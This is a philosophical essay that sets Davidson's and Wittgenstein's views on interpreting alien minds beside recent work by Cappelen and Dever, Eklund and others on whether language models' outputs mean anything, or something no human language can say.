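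Suppose some aliens agree with us about rocks, weather, food and how to mend a pump, and we can translate nearly everything they say on these subjects, which make up a tenth of their conversation. They try to teach us the rest. After fifty years we have learned only a little of it, but we can tell from what they do after speaking that it is often informative and occasionally mistaken. We would then have the required foundation of agreement, and also good evidence that most of their concepts were unlike ours. Davidson could say that we don't know whether the untranslated part contains strange concepts or strange opinions about familiar things, but it would be odd to insist on the latter when fifty years of lessons had failed to connect most of it with anything we know.

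Davidson gives good reason to think that we can't begin to interpret a mind without agreeing with it about something, but his argument doesn't settle how far the rest of its thought could go beyond that agreement, or explain how the two sides come to agree. You and the fisherman had a lot in common before you understood a word he said. You could both see the tide, you both knew that boats need water, and when he pointed at the sea, you looked at the sea and not at his finger.

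## What did Wittgenstein mean by saying we could not understand a talking lion?

In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein (1953) writes, "If a lion could talk, we could not understand him." He also imagines a person who responds to a pointing hand by looking from the fingertip towards the wrist. You could not teach this person the word "sea" by pointing at the sea. Wittgenstein thought that much of language depends on reactions, such as looking where a finger points, that people share without having agreed on them.

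The remark is a paragraph by itself in section xi of Part II of the *Philosophical Investigations*. Wittgenstein wrote Part II between 1946 and 1949, and he does not explain the remark. Some readers take him to mean that the lion's words would have no meaning for us. Others think we could translate the words and still fail to understand the lion. One can also read the remark as a point about what understanding is, rather than as a prediction about lions.

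### The traveller who speaks the language

In this part of section xi, Wittgenstein finds it misleading to think of other people's thoughts and feelings as hidden inside them. When we see someone writhing in pain from an obvious cause, we do not think their feelings are hidden from us. Thoughts can be hidden in more ordinary ways, for example if I talk to myself aloud in a language that nobody else in the room knows, but an interpreter could make those thoughts known.

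He then describes arriving in a country with entirely strange traditions. Even if we have mastered the language, he says, we may not understand the people: "We cannot find our feet with them." He says this is not because we don't know what they are saying to themselves.

Suppose you move to a country where people congratulate a man whose house has burned down. You have spoken the language for years, and you know that their word means "congratulations". The neighbours mean no cruelty when they say they are pleased for him, and he thanks them warmly. You could predict the same scene at the next fire, but you have no idea what to say to the man yourself.

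Next, Wittgenstein considers the sentence "I cannot know what is going on in him". He calls it a picture that expresses a conviction without giving reasons for it. The remark about the lion comes immediately after.

### Would the lion's words mean anything to us?

On the most popular reading, lions live so differently from us that their words could not mean anything to us. Maden (2026), in *Wittgenstein*, suggests that we and the lion would constantly talk past each other even if we had exactly the same vocabulary. This reading starts from Wittgenstein's view that a word's meaning usually lies in its use. In one of his simplest examples, a builder calls out "slab" and his assistant brings him one, and their whole language is four such words. Someone who did not realise that the two men were building something would hear the words without knowing what they meant.

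Wittgenstein writes that "to imagine a language means to imagine a form of life", with its shared activities and reactions. Sandis (2015), in *If Some People Looked Like Elephants and Others Like Cats*, counts only six occurrences of the phrase "form of life" in everything published under Wittgenstein's name. For this reason, the Wittgenstein scholar Peter Hacker doubts that the phrase is central to *Philosophical Investigations*, although he thinks the ideas around it are extremely important. Philosophers also disagree about whether a form of life belongs to a species or to a culture, but an interpreter needs to know about both. All humans get hungry, but not all cultures hold auctions, and a visitor from one that doesn't would have to learn what an auction is before she could understand "Going once".

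In section 206, Wittgenstein imagines an explorer trying to work out when the people of an unknown country are giving orders, obeying them or rebelling. He says the explorer has to rely on "the common behaviour of mankind". In *If a lion could talk*, Baron applies this to lions. Any human language probably has ways of talking about food, families and advice, because all humans eat, have families and advise each other. Lions eat, and a pride is a bit like a family, but they probably do not give advice. They may also do things that are as foreign to us as advice would be to them.

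Section 242 adds that people who communicate must agree in their judgments as well as their definitions. Wittgenstein compares this with measuring. Two people may both define a metre as a hundred centimetres, but if they measured the same table ten times and got ten wildly different lengths, their definition would not be part of any practice of measuring.

These sections explain why a lion's language would be hard to learn, but not why we should understand none of it. Discussing agreement about colours, Wittgenstein says there are evidently differences of degree, and that another people's technique could differ from ours "up to the point of unrecognizability". We would presumably understand more of what a lion said about zebras than of whatever it does instead of giving advice.

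Schroeder (2018), in *God, Lions, and Englishwomen*, gives two reasons for thinking that the lion remark is not about a language we could not understand. The first is that the German sentence says we could not understand *ihn*, the lion, when Wittgenstein could easily have written that we could not understand its language. The second comes from section 207, which describes people who carry on the usual human activities and make what sound like articulate remarks. The sounds matter to their work, which falls into confusion if we gag one of them. But we cannot learn the language, because there is no regular connection between the sounds and what the people do. Wittgenstein concludes that there is not enough regularity to call it a language. Schroeder infers that for Wittgenstein, noises we could not learn to understand would not be a language at all, so he can't have meant that lions might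 speak a language we could not understand.

Wittgenstein does not quite say this in section 207, though it would put him very close to Davidson. The explorer fails to learn the language because the sounds have no regular connection with the people's actions. If a lion's calls were regularly connected with its actions, they would have what these people's sounds lack, even if the connection were too complicated for any human to follow. We might never be able to tell that the connection existed, but that is a separate question.

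### Understanding the words but not the lion

Wittgenstein's drafts connect the lion with the traveller. According to Schroeder, Wittgenstein adds in an early version that a certain kind of behaviour makes the lion an enigma to us. In a later manuscript, he writes that even if someone expressed everything "within him", we would not necessarily understand him. Such a person gets angry when we see no reason for it, and what excites us leaves him unmoved.

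Schroeder's example is a male lion that takes over a pride and kills his predecessor's cubs. If the lion announced in English that he was about to kill them, we would know exactly what the sentence meant but find the behaviour as strange as before. Zoologists explain the behaviour by pointing out that lionesses who lose their cubs soon become fertile again. This explains why lions evolved to behave this way, but it would not help someone trying to see the matter as the lion does.

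Being able to predict people is not enough to understand them either. In a Monty Python sketch that Schroeder describes, a shop assistant puts a bag over his head whenever anyone says "mattress", which is predictable but makes no sense. Nor is it enough that people behave reasonably. Wittgenstein noted in 1948 that a European might feel he would never understand Englishwomen, who were presumably neither erratic nor mad. Schroeder thinks the European lacked affinity with them. We understand others in this demanding sense only if we can imagine reacting as they do, so we may fail to understand someone just because we don't share her sense of humour.

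Sandis gives an example from the cartoon *Futurama*, in which two aliens watch an episode of *Friends* and laugh at all the jokes. Then one asks the other, in English, why Ross, the largest friend, does not simply eat the other five. We understand the question, but we can't imagine asking it.

The philosopher Steven Burns, who wrote about the lion in 1994, thought that such failures need not be permanent. The lion's way of talking would depend on shared practices that might take years to build. In the meantime, it can help to look for something in our own lives that resembles what puzzles us. Burns took an example from his teacher Peter Winch. Alasdair MacIntyre had found no sense in the beliefs of a people who carry their souls in pieces of wood and anoint themselves as if for burial when they lose one. Winch asked him to think of someone who loses an engagement ring that is also a family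 heirloom. The comparison makes the anointing much less baffling, though it does not prove that a soul can be in a piece of wood.

### What the lion is for

Schroeder thinks Wittgenstein used the lion to attack the idea that understanding someone means seeing what is going on in their mind. If that idea were right, we would understand a lion that told us its thoughts. Since we wouldn't, the idea must be wrong.

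A few pages earlier, Wittgenstein says that if God had looked into our minds, he could not have seen whom we were speaking of. Schroeder explains the point with chess. Suppose a friend says "Let's play chess", and you know of regional versions with slightly different rules. Your friend can tell you which version he meant, but he did not run through the rules in the three seconds it took him to speak, so even God would not have found them passing through your friend's mind.

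Wittgenstein thought that hearing someone's thoughts can help us understand that person, but the lion is a reminder that it does not always help. In a passage that Sandis quotes, Wittgenstein imagines a man who behaves as if complicated thoughts were going through his head. When the man recites these thoughts, we see how they lead to his actions, and he no longer puzzles us.

The text around the remark therefore supports the view that we could translate what the lion said without understanding the lion. It also supports Schroeder's account of why this mattered to Wittgenstein, which depends on that view, because the example of the lion counts against the picture only if the lion could speak plainly and still baffle us. Sections 206 and 242 are good evidence that Wittgenstein also thought language depends on a shared form of life, but he was not discussing that on the page where he mentions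 the lion.

### Lions get hungry too

Many people's first reaction is that we would understand a talking lion quite well. Lions and humans both get hungry, avoid danger and chase things. If a lion said, "There are zebras by the river, and I haven't eaten for three days," we would understand it without any explanation. Sandis (2025), in *Understanding the Lion for Real*, quotes a critic who thinks Wittgenstein might have agreed that we could understand the lion if he had watched some animals.

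This is a strong objection to the claim that the lion's words would mean nothing to us, and section 206 makes it stronger, since eating is something we have in common with lions. The objection is weaker against the other reading, because a traveller can follow remarks about lunch and still be lost. But Wittgenstein wrote "could not". Sandis observes that understanding comes in degrees, and that we can understand a person completely in one respect and not at all in another. Wittgenstein would have been safer saying that there is a lot about the lion we might not understand.

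The science writer Stephen Budiansky took the title of *If a Lion Could Talk*, his 1998 book on animal intelligence, from the remark. He replied that we probably could understand a talking lion, but that its mind would have changed so much that it would no longer be a lion. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker, interpreting Wittgenstein, similarly concluded that lions' natural behaviour is too far from ours for any of their noises to count as speech, and that a talking lion in a fairy tale is really a human in the shape of a lion. Schroeder answers that we often make good points by supposing something impossible. For example, "If I were you, I would stop smoking" is sensible advice, although I could never be you.

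Budiansky's reply still limits what we can learn from the lion, since anyone who imagines a talking lion has to decide how much of its life stays the same. A lion that promises to leave the goats alone, and apologises when it breaks its promise, already has a good deal in common with us. Burns pointed out that once we suppose the lion talks, we also have to think about the community of speakers it belongs to. The people in the traveller's story don't raise this difficulty, because they are human, so they are better evidence than the lion that someone can master a language and still not understand its speakers.

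Some dogs learn to use human words in a small way, by pressing the right button to play a word such as "walk" that their owner has recorded. Sandis, in *Wittgenstein and why AI cannot talk to animals*, compares this with Wittgenstein's suggestion that a child learns to say "I am in pain" in place of crying. He is much more sceptical of claims that AI will translate the sounds animals make to each other. He also thinks that animals may have concepts we lack, because sharing a concept requires sharing a form of life and its everyday practices. Dogs may well have such concepts for smells, but Sandis's requirement seems too strict. If we had to take part in a practice to have its concepts, an atheist could not understand what a sacrament is.

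### Davidson's interpreter and Wittgenstein's traveller

Davidson and Wittgenstein agree that nobody can interpret a speaker without some common ground. For Davidson, that ground is shared belief, since charity requires you to assume that the fisherman is right about the tide. Wittgenstein says in section 241 that the agreement between human beings in the language they use is agreement in form of life, not in opinions. Hans-Johann Glock, whom Sandis quotes, takes this to mean that interpreters and speakers need similar patterns of behaviour, and therefore similar senses, needs and emotions. He expects that we would be at a loss with spherical Martians. The two positions are closer than they sound, because Wittgenstein also requires agreement in judgments in section 242, and Davidson's interpreter finds out what the fisherman believes partly by watching what he does.

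Wittgenstein and Davidson differ more over what remains after translation. Davidson's interpreter wants a theory of when each sentence is true, together with a plausible account of what the speaker believes. In the country of the burned house, you had both and still could not find your feet with the neighbours. Davidson could say that you understood them and merely failed to sympathise with them. This is a reasonable description, and it means that the lion is not a counterexample to his argument, because a lion whose speech we can translate does not have an untranslatable conceptual scheme. But people who wonder whether we could understand an alien mind usually want more than a translation.

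Wittgenstein also finds it easier than Davidson to make sense of concepts unlike ours. In the section after the one about the lion, he asks anyone who believes that our concepts are absolutely the correct ones to imagine that certain very general facts of nature were different. They would then understand how people might form different concepts. For example, if solid objects swelled and shrank all day with no pattern, we would have little use for length, and might describe a table by which doors it could get through at the moment. In this way, we can learn the point of a strange concept without learning to apply it. We can see that the deep-sea animals would sort currents as they do because it helps them find food, but we still could not sort the currents ourselves.

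### Machines that have our words

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from enormous amounts of human text by predicting how it continues. They share much less of our way of living than a lion does, even though they have far more of our words. They never get hungry, and they didn't learn to say "It hurts" as children do, from adults who comforted them after a fall.

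Several recent writers think that language models therefore lack something essential. Zhou (2025), in an essay on Wittgenstein's view of meaning as use, argues that these models reproduce patterns of use without taking part in the practices that give those patterns their point. If you promise to feed a neighbour's cat and then forget, the neighbour will hold you responsible. Zhou thinks our words could not mean what they do without this kind of accountability. Zhou also describes AI systems as passive because they speak only when spoken to, but this no longer fits AI agents that work for hours on a single instruction and choose their own next steps.

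In *Alone Together*, Beran (2026) describes trying to talk to ChatGPT about music. He wanted songs with a mood he called "melancholic euphoria", and gave a song by the band Stereolab as an example. ChatGPT replied with fluent descriptions and mostly unhelpful suggestions. His friends' suggestions may be no better, but a hopeless one from them is part of the fun. They tease him for rambling, press him to be clearer, and trust that he is trying to say something. ChatGPT can produce the same teasing sentences if he asks, but he does not know what it would be like for ChatGPT to let him down. Beran connects this with section 206. Against a background of shared human behaviour, a friend's mistake can be silly, cute or eye-opening, whereas the same words from a chatbot "remain in a vacuum".

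Beran says he is describing our present concepts and attitudes, not what chatbots can do or will be able to do. His experience would be weak evidence about chatbots in any case. The strangest suggestions came from an old version of ChatGPT, and a later one sometimes proposed songs that were already on his playlist. His friends also had a considerable advantage because they had spent evenings listening to records with him.

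Other Wittgensteinians whom Beran discusses disagree about how much like us a speaker has to be. Pelland et al. (2024) argue that we cannot interpret language models' mistakes as systematic, because we lack shared ground with the models. When a child says "goed" instead of "went", we can tell which rule she is following, but they think a model's mistakes are essentially "ruleless". Williams (2025) argues that people who relate to chatbots as persons are borrowing an attitude that belongs among human beings. Standish (2026) worries that people who talk of AI "thinking" overlook the role of feelings. But Abdel-Rahman (2024) uses Wittgenstein to argue that Noam Chomsky and Robert Brandom base their objections to AI on an unjustifiably human picture of intelligence. Gubelmann (2023) holds that models still fall short of linguistic understanding, but sees no inherent obstacle to their mastering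 a language, because mastery consists in use.

One can go further than Gubelmann and argue that language models already have part of our form of life. The text they learn from records people quarrelling, giving directions, consoling each other and correcting each other's recipes, so it contains much about what people do before and after they speak. People then use the models in the same activities. If a cook tells a model that her sauce has split and it answers that the pan was too hot, she may act on that answer, and she will complain if the sauce gets worse. Wittgenstein asks whether someone who acts on the call "Slab!" in the right way doesn't thereby understand it. A program that fetches the file you ask for seems to do much the same as the builder's assistant who brings the slab.

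Wittgenstein also gives us reasons to be cautious. He imagines two people yelling and stamping their feet in a way that we could translate, with suitable rules, into a game of chess. He doubts that we would have any right to say they were playing a game. People play chess as part of a custom of playing games, and a performance can match the moves without belonging to any such custom. Similarly, he thinks we could perhaps train a dog to howl as if it were in pain, but the dog would not be pretending, because the surroundings needed for pretence would be missing. The surroundings of condolence may also be missing when a chatbot writes "I'm so sorry for your loss".

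How far a language model shares our form of life probably varies from one word to another. A model that finds a mistake in a proof or repairs a program takes part in most of what we do with "prime number" or "file", and it is hard to say what it lacks. With "toothache", it has only what people have written about it to draw on, since it never winces or needs a dentist. This variation fits Wittgenstein's remark about differences of degree.

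In 1949 Wittgenstein wrote to the economist Piero Sraffa that people find it terribly difficult to understand each other. He thought that our similar looks mislead us, and that we would not expect to understand each other if some of us looked like elephants and others like cats. Sandis took the title of his article from this letter. With language models, the misleading resemblance is in the words. When a model writes that it "wants" to help or is "worried" about a deadline, a colleague might have written the same sentence, so we easily assume that similar reactions lie behind it.

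## Could an AI's outputs mean something no human language can say?

If a language model's familiar words can mislead us about its reactions, they might also mislead us about its meanings. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, the philosophers of language Cappelen and Dever (2024) argue that an AI system could have alien content, meaning content that no human language now expresses, and that we could still find ways to communicate with it. In an earlier book, they tried to extend theories of human meaning to machines. Here they ask what follows if those theories can't be extended far enough.

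### A pattern in the death records

People often build AI systems to answer questions they have already put into words. A program that reads medical scans is useful only if its outputs mean that a tumour is malignant or benign, so its designers want it to share our concepts. Cappelen and Dever contrast this with a case where people in a community are dying younger and nobody can work out why. Researchers give a data-mining system everything they have, from hospital records and crime reports to weather patterns and the movements of cars. The system finds a crucial factor and gives examples of it: several hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure.

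The factor may be a disease that nobody had noticed, in which case we only need to name it. But it may not fit "disease", "violence" or any of our other categories, and then we would hardly know what sort of thing to look for. Even so, we would know that the system is using a predicate, because it sorts things into those that have the factor and those that don't, as we do when we call things poisonous. Cappelen and Dever think we might learn the predicate from examples, or make do with the nearest concept of our own.

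With so much data, some patterns will match the deaths by luck, so the researchers would want to test the factor in other towns. If it predicted deaths there too, they would have good reason to think the system had found a real distinction, but they still wouldn't know what the patients had in common with the birds. They would be in much the same position as the sailor with the lamp. The example doesn't show that humans could never learn the distinction.

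Cappelen and Dever's other example is a system that makes maps, which need not contain anything like a noun or a verb. We can already read some unusual maps, such as one that places cities by travel time and so puts distant capitals close together if they have a direct flight. Cappelen and Dever imagine a system that keeps redesigning its maps, giving up ordinary geometry, mixing space, time and politics in one layout, and using symbols that depend on one another for their meaning. They would not be surprised if we eventually failed to recognise the results as maps. Perhaps we could follow if the system taught us each change in turn, but we might see only the last map.

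An AI could also express alien content in plain English. If a bank's computer prints "Lucie is high risk", the output might not mean that Lucie is high risk. The system may be tracking some other distinction that a programmer has labelled with our words. Cappelen and Dever add that the sentences of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, might express something like constraints on probabilities rather than claims that are true or false. "It will rain" would then work more like an instruction to become more confident of rain than like a statement.

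An AI's outputs could mean something no human language can say, but the way people use those outputs gives us evidence about how likely that is. People cook from a model's recipes and repair cars with its advice. If "salt" in its sentences meant something other than salt, many of the recipes would fail. One can still invent a strange meaning that fits every use, as Quine did with his undetached rabbit parts. But a strange meaning that made a practical difference would show up somewhere, most likely in uses that people seldom check.

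### Would Davidson accept this?

Cappelen and Dever expect a follower of Quine and Davidson to object that we can always attempt radical translation and will always get a result. The first of their two replies is that the attempt may produce no translation. We might recognise an activity as intelligent and see that beliefs and desires guide it, yet find that none of our categories group things the way it does.

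We could always replace the data miner's term with a list, such as "is one of these patients, or one of these birds, or this area of high pressure", just as a list would have fitted all the answers about zorbs. But a list does not tell us whether the next patient has the factor, so Cappelen and Dever are right that it is not a translation. Davidson, however, never said every predicate must have a translation. He allowed local breakdowns when we understand enough of what surrounds them, and here we understand that the term applies to patients and birds and has something to do with early death. To answer his main argument, Cappelen and Dever would need a case where nearly everything fails to translate and we can still tell that beliefs guide the activity.

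Cappelen and Dever's second reply, which they consider more important, is that radical translation may have no starting point. An interpreter starts from what a speaker believes, wants or does for a reason, but they say that familiar AI systems have nothing like desires and only something analogous to beliefs.

Davidson would agree that the interpreter cannot begin, but he would conclude that there is no speech to interpret, because he held that speech requires "a multitude of finely discriminated intentions and beliefs". The reply therefore works only if something can have content without believing or intending anything. A thermometer seems to meet this condition, but its reading has content only because the people who made it and read it already have the concept of temperature. If an AI system got its content from us in the same way, the content would probably be ours. The data miner is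 a more promising case because people built it to find out what was shortening lives, and nobody knew the answer in advance.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have literal meaning only if someone has the right kind of intentions, and that language models cannot plausibly have them. They also deny that deference could take the place of intentions. If they are right, a chatbot's sentences have no literal meaning at all, whether ordinary or alien.

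The premise that AI systems have nothing like desires was easier to accept in the days of GPT-3. An AI agent behaves very much as if it wanted something when it spends a day repairing a program, tries another method when one fails, and stops when the program works. Cappelen and Dever have since defended the view that models like ChatGPT have beliefs and desires. On that view, an interpreter has beliefs and desires to identify, and their second reply no longer applies to such models.

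### Bridging: from "ouch" to "I am in pain"

When we have no content that matches a machine's, we might still find one that corresponds to it. Cappelen and Dever call this bridging. Sometimes a similar content is enough. The logician Gottlob Frege doubted that two people ever attach exactly the same sense to a name, but they can still use it to talk about the same person. Sometimes one content is part of another. A verbal description of a painting captures only some of what the painting shows, and we might understand part of an AI's output in the same way.

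Their more interesting example is "ouch". Someone who says "ouch" expresses pain without reporting it, so what she says is neither true nor false. "I am in pain" does report it, so the two differ in meaning. But if you respond to "ouch" as though she had said "I am in pain", you will ask where it hurts and fetch a bandage, which is usually all she needs. The match is imperfect because you can deny the report or put it after "if", but you can't do either with "ouch".

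They take another example from David Lewis's theory of what people think about themselves. On Lewis's view, when Ana says "I am hungry", the content is the property of being hungry, which she ascribes to herself. If Luis says it too, he expresses the same content. Other philosophers think that contents are propositions, which are true or false regardless of who is speaking. Their theories don't include Lewis's contents, but they can match Ana's remark with the proposition that Ana is hungry, and Luis's with the proposition that Luis is.

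Cappelen and Dever suggest finding the right match by asking what a content does for whoever uses it, and then looking for a content of ours that does something similar. This is easy with "ouch", because we know what people do when they are in pain, but it could be hard with an AI system. Philosophers usually say that contents explain what people do, let us judge whether they are being rational, and help them change one another's beliefs. If a system did nothing comparable, we would not know what a matching content of ours should do. A match could also work well in every case we had seen and fail in the next one.

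### Integration: borrowing the machine's concept

Cappelen and Dever's other proposal, integration, is that we should acquire the alien content and use it ourselves. Suppose that a red light on the machine flashes for some objects and not for others, and we introduce the word "gloobish" for whatever the light is detecting. We can do this in two ways:

- **Semantic deference** makes the machine part of the meaning. "Gloobish" means "has the feature that the AI system picks out when its red light flashes".
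- **Metasemantic deference** uses the machine only to fix the meaning. If the system is in fact picking out a certain feature, "gloobish" simply means that feature.

If the engineers had connected the light to a different detector, it would have flashed for different objects. With semantic deference, those objects would have been gloobish. With metasemantic deference, the gloobish objects would have stayed the same. We rely on metasemantic deference all the time. Hilary Putnam said he could not tell an elm from a beech, but "elm" still meant elm when he said it, because he deferred to people who could. Elms existed before experts did, so the word does not mean "tree that experts call an elm".

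Semantic deference is easy, but it does little to help us understand alien content. Cappelen and Dever point out that we could define "iliadic" to mean whatever the opening words of the *Iliad* mean in Greek. A person who knew no Greek could then use the word and be no closer to understanding Homer. They want metasemantic deference, which would make the alien content a content of our own language, but they see several ways it could fail. Perhaps we can defer only to someone we respect and consider knowledgeable, and an AI system is not a suitable object of respect. Or perhaps deference passes meanings between people but not from machines to people.

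Whether we could acquire the content also depends on what gives the machine's terms their meaning. If they get it through causal contact among their users, we might become users ourselves by interacting with the systems for long enough. Lewis thought human languages rest on conventions of trust and truthfulness. If the machine's language needed such conventions, and AI systems could not take part in them, there would be no shared practice for us to join.

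The worry about respect seems minor. A chemist can name an unknown substance after the detector that first registered it, and the name will refer to that substance whatever she thinks of the detector. A more serious limitation is that deference might succeed without giving us much understanding. We could truly say that a stone is gloobish while knowing as little about gloobishness as about what comets do when they flet.

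### What stops a pet rock from talking?

What gives a machine's terms their meaning is a question for metasemantics, the theory of what makes words or states mean what they do. Many philosophers think "Aristotle" refers to a certain Greek philosopher because a chain of uses leads from us back to him, not because he fits a description we have in mind. Cappelen and Dever regard this as a fact about how we happen to behave. People who ignored a name's history and went by descriptions would have a language that worked differently.

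A machine's language might get its meaning in yet another way. Cappelen and Dever suggest, for example, that GPT-3's "snow is white" could get its meaning from the way Common Crawl, the web archive used in its training, extracts and stores text. But if we allow explanations this unfamiliar, it is hard to say which ones to rule out. They imagine Alex claiming that a pet rock is saying it is snowing. Beth objects that the rock has no beliefs or intentions and takes part in no conventions. Alex replies that these are requirements for people, and that rocks get their meanings from the position of their quartz crystals.

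Cappelen and Dever explain what is wrong with Alex's reply by comparing meaning to a recession. Creatures without money or jobs could still have a recession if they bartered and their trade fell off in the right way. But their recession could not consist in everybody needing a haircut, because a recession is a slowdown in economic growth, which has nothing to do with haircuts. Similarly, if content consists of truth conditions, whatever produces content must be able to explain why one state is true in some situations and another state in others. A creature that reacts differently to snow and sunshine has something that could explain this, but the crystals do not, because they stay where they are in all weather.

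This answer assumes that we and the machine both have contents with truth conditions. For cases where that assumption fails, Cappelen and Dever look at what content is for. Their example is an AI system that helps guide the world economy, whose outputs supposedly have probability distributions over strategies for certain games as their contents. The advice to play rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each is a simple example of such a distribution. It is neither true nor false, but it is better than the advice to play rock every time. The economic AI would get these contents from games it simulates, alone and with other systems, and from how stock markets react to its outputs.

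Cappelen and Dever's reason for calling these distributions contents is that contents let us assess actions, and the steps from one state to another, as rational or not. The economic AI doesn't act or change its mind as a person does, but we can assess how well it guides the economy and how well it reorganises itself to spot new opportunities. If the distributions make the best sense of the AI as something we can assess in these ways, they serve the purpose of contents. Alex can't make a similar case for the rock, because the rock does nothing that could go well or badly.

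The answer deals with the rock, but it may attribute content to too many things. We can assess how well a thermostat controls a room, yet few people think its outputs mean anything. The contents of the economic AI are also less alien than they seem. We can describe them in English, and if the games were simple enough, we could write the probabilities down. Cappelen and Dever could reply that describing the kind of content a machine has is not the same as expressing it, just as you can know that a Hungarian letter contains advice without knowing what the advice is. That is fair, but it means that the difficulty comes from the complexity of the games, and complexity alone puts the distributions in the same class as Hofweber's list of distances between grains of sand.

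### Is there a ladder of explanations?

Cappelen and Dever arrange these explanations in levels. In semantics, we say that "Aristotle" refers to Aristotle. Metasemantics explains that it does so because of the chain of uses. Meta-metasemantics explains why the chain matters. It may matter because we use names to pass on information about distant things we know only imperfectly. If we and a machine have nothing in common at one level, we can look for something in common at the next, and Cappelen and Dever see no limit in principle to how far up we might have to go.

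In *AI and Alien Languages*, Eklund thinks it is a problem if each level determines the one below it, because every fact about meaning would then depend on an endless series of further facts, and many philosophers doubt that dependence can go on forever. He proposes a simpler picture, in which a general metasemantics would explain what determines the meaning of any expression in any language, and narrower theories would apply it to particular languages. The general theory does not make the narrower ones true. Similarly, all metals expand when heated, including iron, but this general truth is not a further cause of iron's expansion.

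Eklund also doubts that we needed AI to show that existing theories are too closely tied to human beings, because Davidson's Swampman already shows this. Swampman is an exact physical copy of a person, formed by chance, so he has no evolutionary past. On theories where thoughts get their content from evolution, he has no thoughts, which is hard to believe of someone physically just like us. Swampman may even be the better example, because one can always say that an AI system has no contents and that it is merely convenient to treat it as if it did.

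Eklund's picture seems an improvement, and Cappelen and Dever could accept it while giving up little, since they can keep their point about what content is for and make it part of the general theory. But they would then need an account of content that covers every possible language, which nobody has.

### Three ways for a language to be strange

Eklund finds three different things in Cappelen and Dever's examples, and he thinks only two of them deserve to be called alien:

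| What is unfamiliar | Example | Alien, according to Eklund? |
|---|---|---|
| What the predicates group together | A word for a factor shared by patients, birds and weather | No |
| The kinds of words that make up a sentence | A language with no names or predicates | Yes |
| What a sentence as a whole does | Outputs that describe things but have no truth conditions | Yes |

The data miner's word is a grue-like predicate. It may be too strange for us to learn in practice, but it is the same kind of word as "green". Eklund thinks it obvious that there could be languages with such words, and he would not be surprised if some human language already had a few. His *The metaphysics of talking to aliens* gives another example, a language invented by Jorge Luis Borges that has no nouns, in which "The moon rose above the river" becomes "upward behind the onstreaming it mooned". This language is odd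 but not alien, because it still relies on verbs, which we have too.

In *Varieties of Alienness*, Eklund has since made the idea more precise. One language is alien relative to another if it has kinds of words, or ways of combining them, that the other lacks. For example, English is alien relative to a language whose speakers can say "It is raining" and "It is cold" but have no "not", "or" or "if". A language is alien without qualification if it is alien relative to every familiar language, and thoroughly alien if its sentences contain only unfamiliar kinds of expressions.

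It is harder to imagine what could replace a whole sentence. Eklund borrows a story from the linguist Andrew Carstairs-McCarthy, in which a human explains to a Martian that noun phrases refer to things and combine with verb phrases to make sentences, which are true or false. The Martian assumes that sentences then combine with something else to make a further kind of unit, with its own relation to the world, and so on. The human says that we stop at sentences, but it is surprisingly hard to say why.

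### "Socrates Plato"

A language can look alien and still express thoughts that ours can express. The philosopher Peter Sullivan, developing an idea of Frank Ramsey's, described sentences made entirely of expressions of one type, as if "Socrates Plato" were a complete statement. He thought such a language would belong to a form of thought quite unlike ours. But we could easily adopt a rule that two names side by side mean that the first person taught the second. "Socrates Plato" would then mean that Socrates taught Plato, and the order of the names would express what English expresses with a verb.

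Eklund calls the general problem the disguise objection. If someone offers you an alien sentence and explains it in English, you can say it was a familiar thought in disguise. If they explain it only in the alien language, you can doubt that it means anything. This makes alien languages hard to establish by example, though Eklund does not think it shows they are impossible.

Eklund separates the question of whether a candidate represents anything from the question of whether it does so in an unfamiliar way. One possible test for the second is what a creature thinks when it reads "Socrates Plato". If it thinks a thought with two names and a relation, the language is alien only on the surface. If its thought also consists of two expressions of the same type and nothing else, the language may really be alien. Eklund is unsure whether he accepts this test. Another approach is to start with a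 theory of propositions and work out what kind the sentence expresses. A more relaxed approach is to count even superficial differences as enough.

The same problem affects Cappelen and Dever's maps. In *Alien Structure*, a review of Eklund's 2024 book of that name, Mahant (2025) reports Eklund's view that maps may express the same kind of propositions as English sentences, despite looking nothing like them. Mahant responds that if very different symbols can express familiar contents, then familiar symbols might express alien ones, and we need some way to tell which they express. Mahant suggests that we may have to study the conventions and mental capacities of whoever uses the language.

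Eklund considers an argument by Gabe Dupre, who accepts Noam Chomsky's view that humans learn language with the help of inborn structures specific to it. Deep learning, the method behind language models, instead uses general learning techniques to reproduce what people say. If Dupre is right, a model's sentences might look like English but have a different structure, or none of the usual kind. Eklund calls this speculation and notes that a general learner could still arrive at exactly the structure of English. He finds it more plausible that AI systems might develop an alien language if they invented their own.

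### Why believe that alien languages are possible?

Eklund argues mainly by asking "why not?" Human languages already contain many kinds of resources, and he thinks it would be something of a miracle if they contained every possible kind. He then considers reasons to think they do. Davidson held that every sentence involves predication, and Lewis that a theory of meaning must deal with truth conditions. Eklund replies that both seem to generalise from the languages we know.

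The argument is fairly persuasive for languages with a few unfamiliar additions, since logicians have often added new devices to their languages and there is no sign that they have finished. The argument is weaker for thoroughly alien languages, as Eklund recognises, because being able to keep adding to a language does not show that we could replace everything in it. It also assumes that there are many possible ways of building a sentence. Minsky thought that some simple ideas have no close alternatives, and if the same is true of ways of building a sentence, it would not be surprising for us to have found the main ones.

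Eklund looks for candidates using what he calls the false theory strategy. Philosophers have proposed many incompatible theories of how language works, so most of them are false of our language, but some may be true of another possible language. For example, some philosophers have tried to explain truth as a kind of provability. This looks wrong for English, since the number of Hofweber's grains of sand was odd or even whether or not anyone could prove it. But we can imagine speakers who aim only to say what they can prove. They would reject both "It was odd" and "It was even", and they would not think they had left anything out. Their language would be only slightly alien, and we can follow it without much trouble.

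### Could we speak an alien language anyway?

Integration suggests a way around the limits of our language, and Richardson (2026), in *How to Speak an Alien Language*, uses something like it against Eklund. If angels used the word "flurg", we could stipulate that our word "F" refers to whatever "flurg" refers to, if anything. Eklund anticipated this move and answered that we would still not represent the thing the way the angels do. Richardson responds by stipulating that "F" also has whatever features of logical form make "flurg" a good representation. He admits that this may be impossible in practice, but he sees nothing that makes it impossible in principle.

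We probably can't give a word a structure just by announcing that it has one. Even if we could, Richardson agrees that we would lack something the angels have. He distinguishes knowing that a sentence has a certain meaning from directly entertaining the thought it expresses. With "F" we might manage only the first. He therefore proposes that a language is alien if understanding it directly takes mental resources that we don't use to understand familiar languages. A language that one could follow only by forming mental images might be an example, even though humans can form such images.

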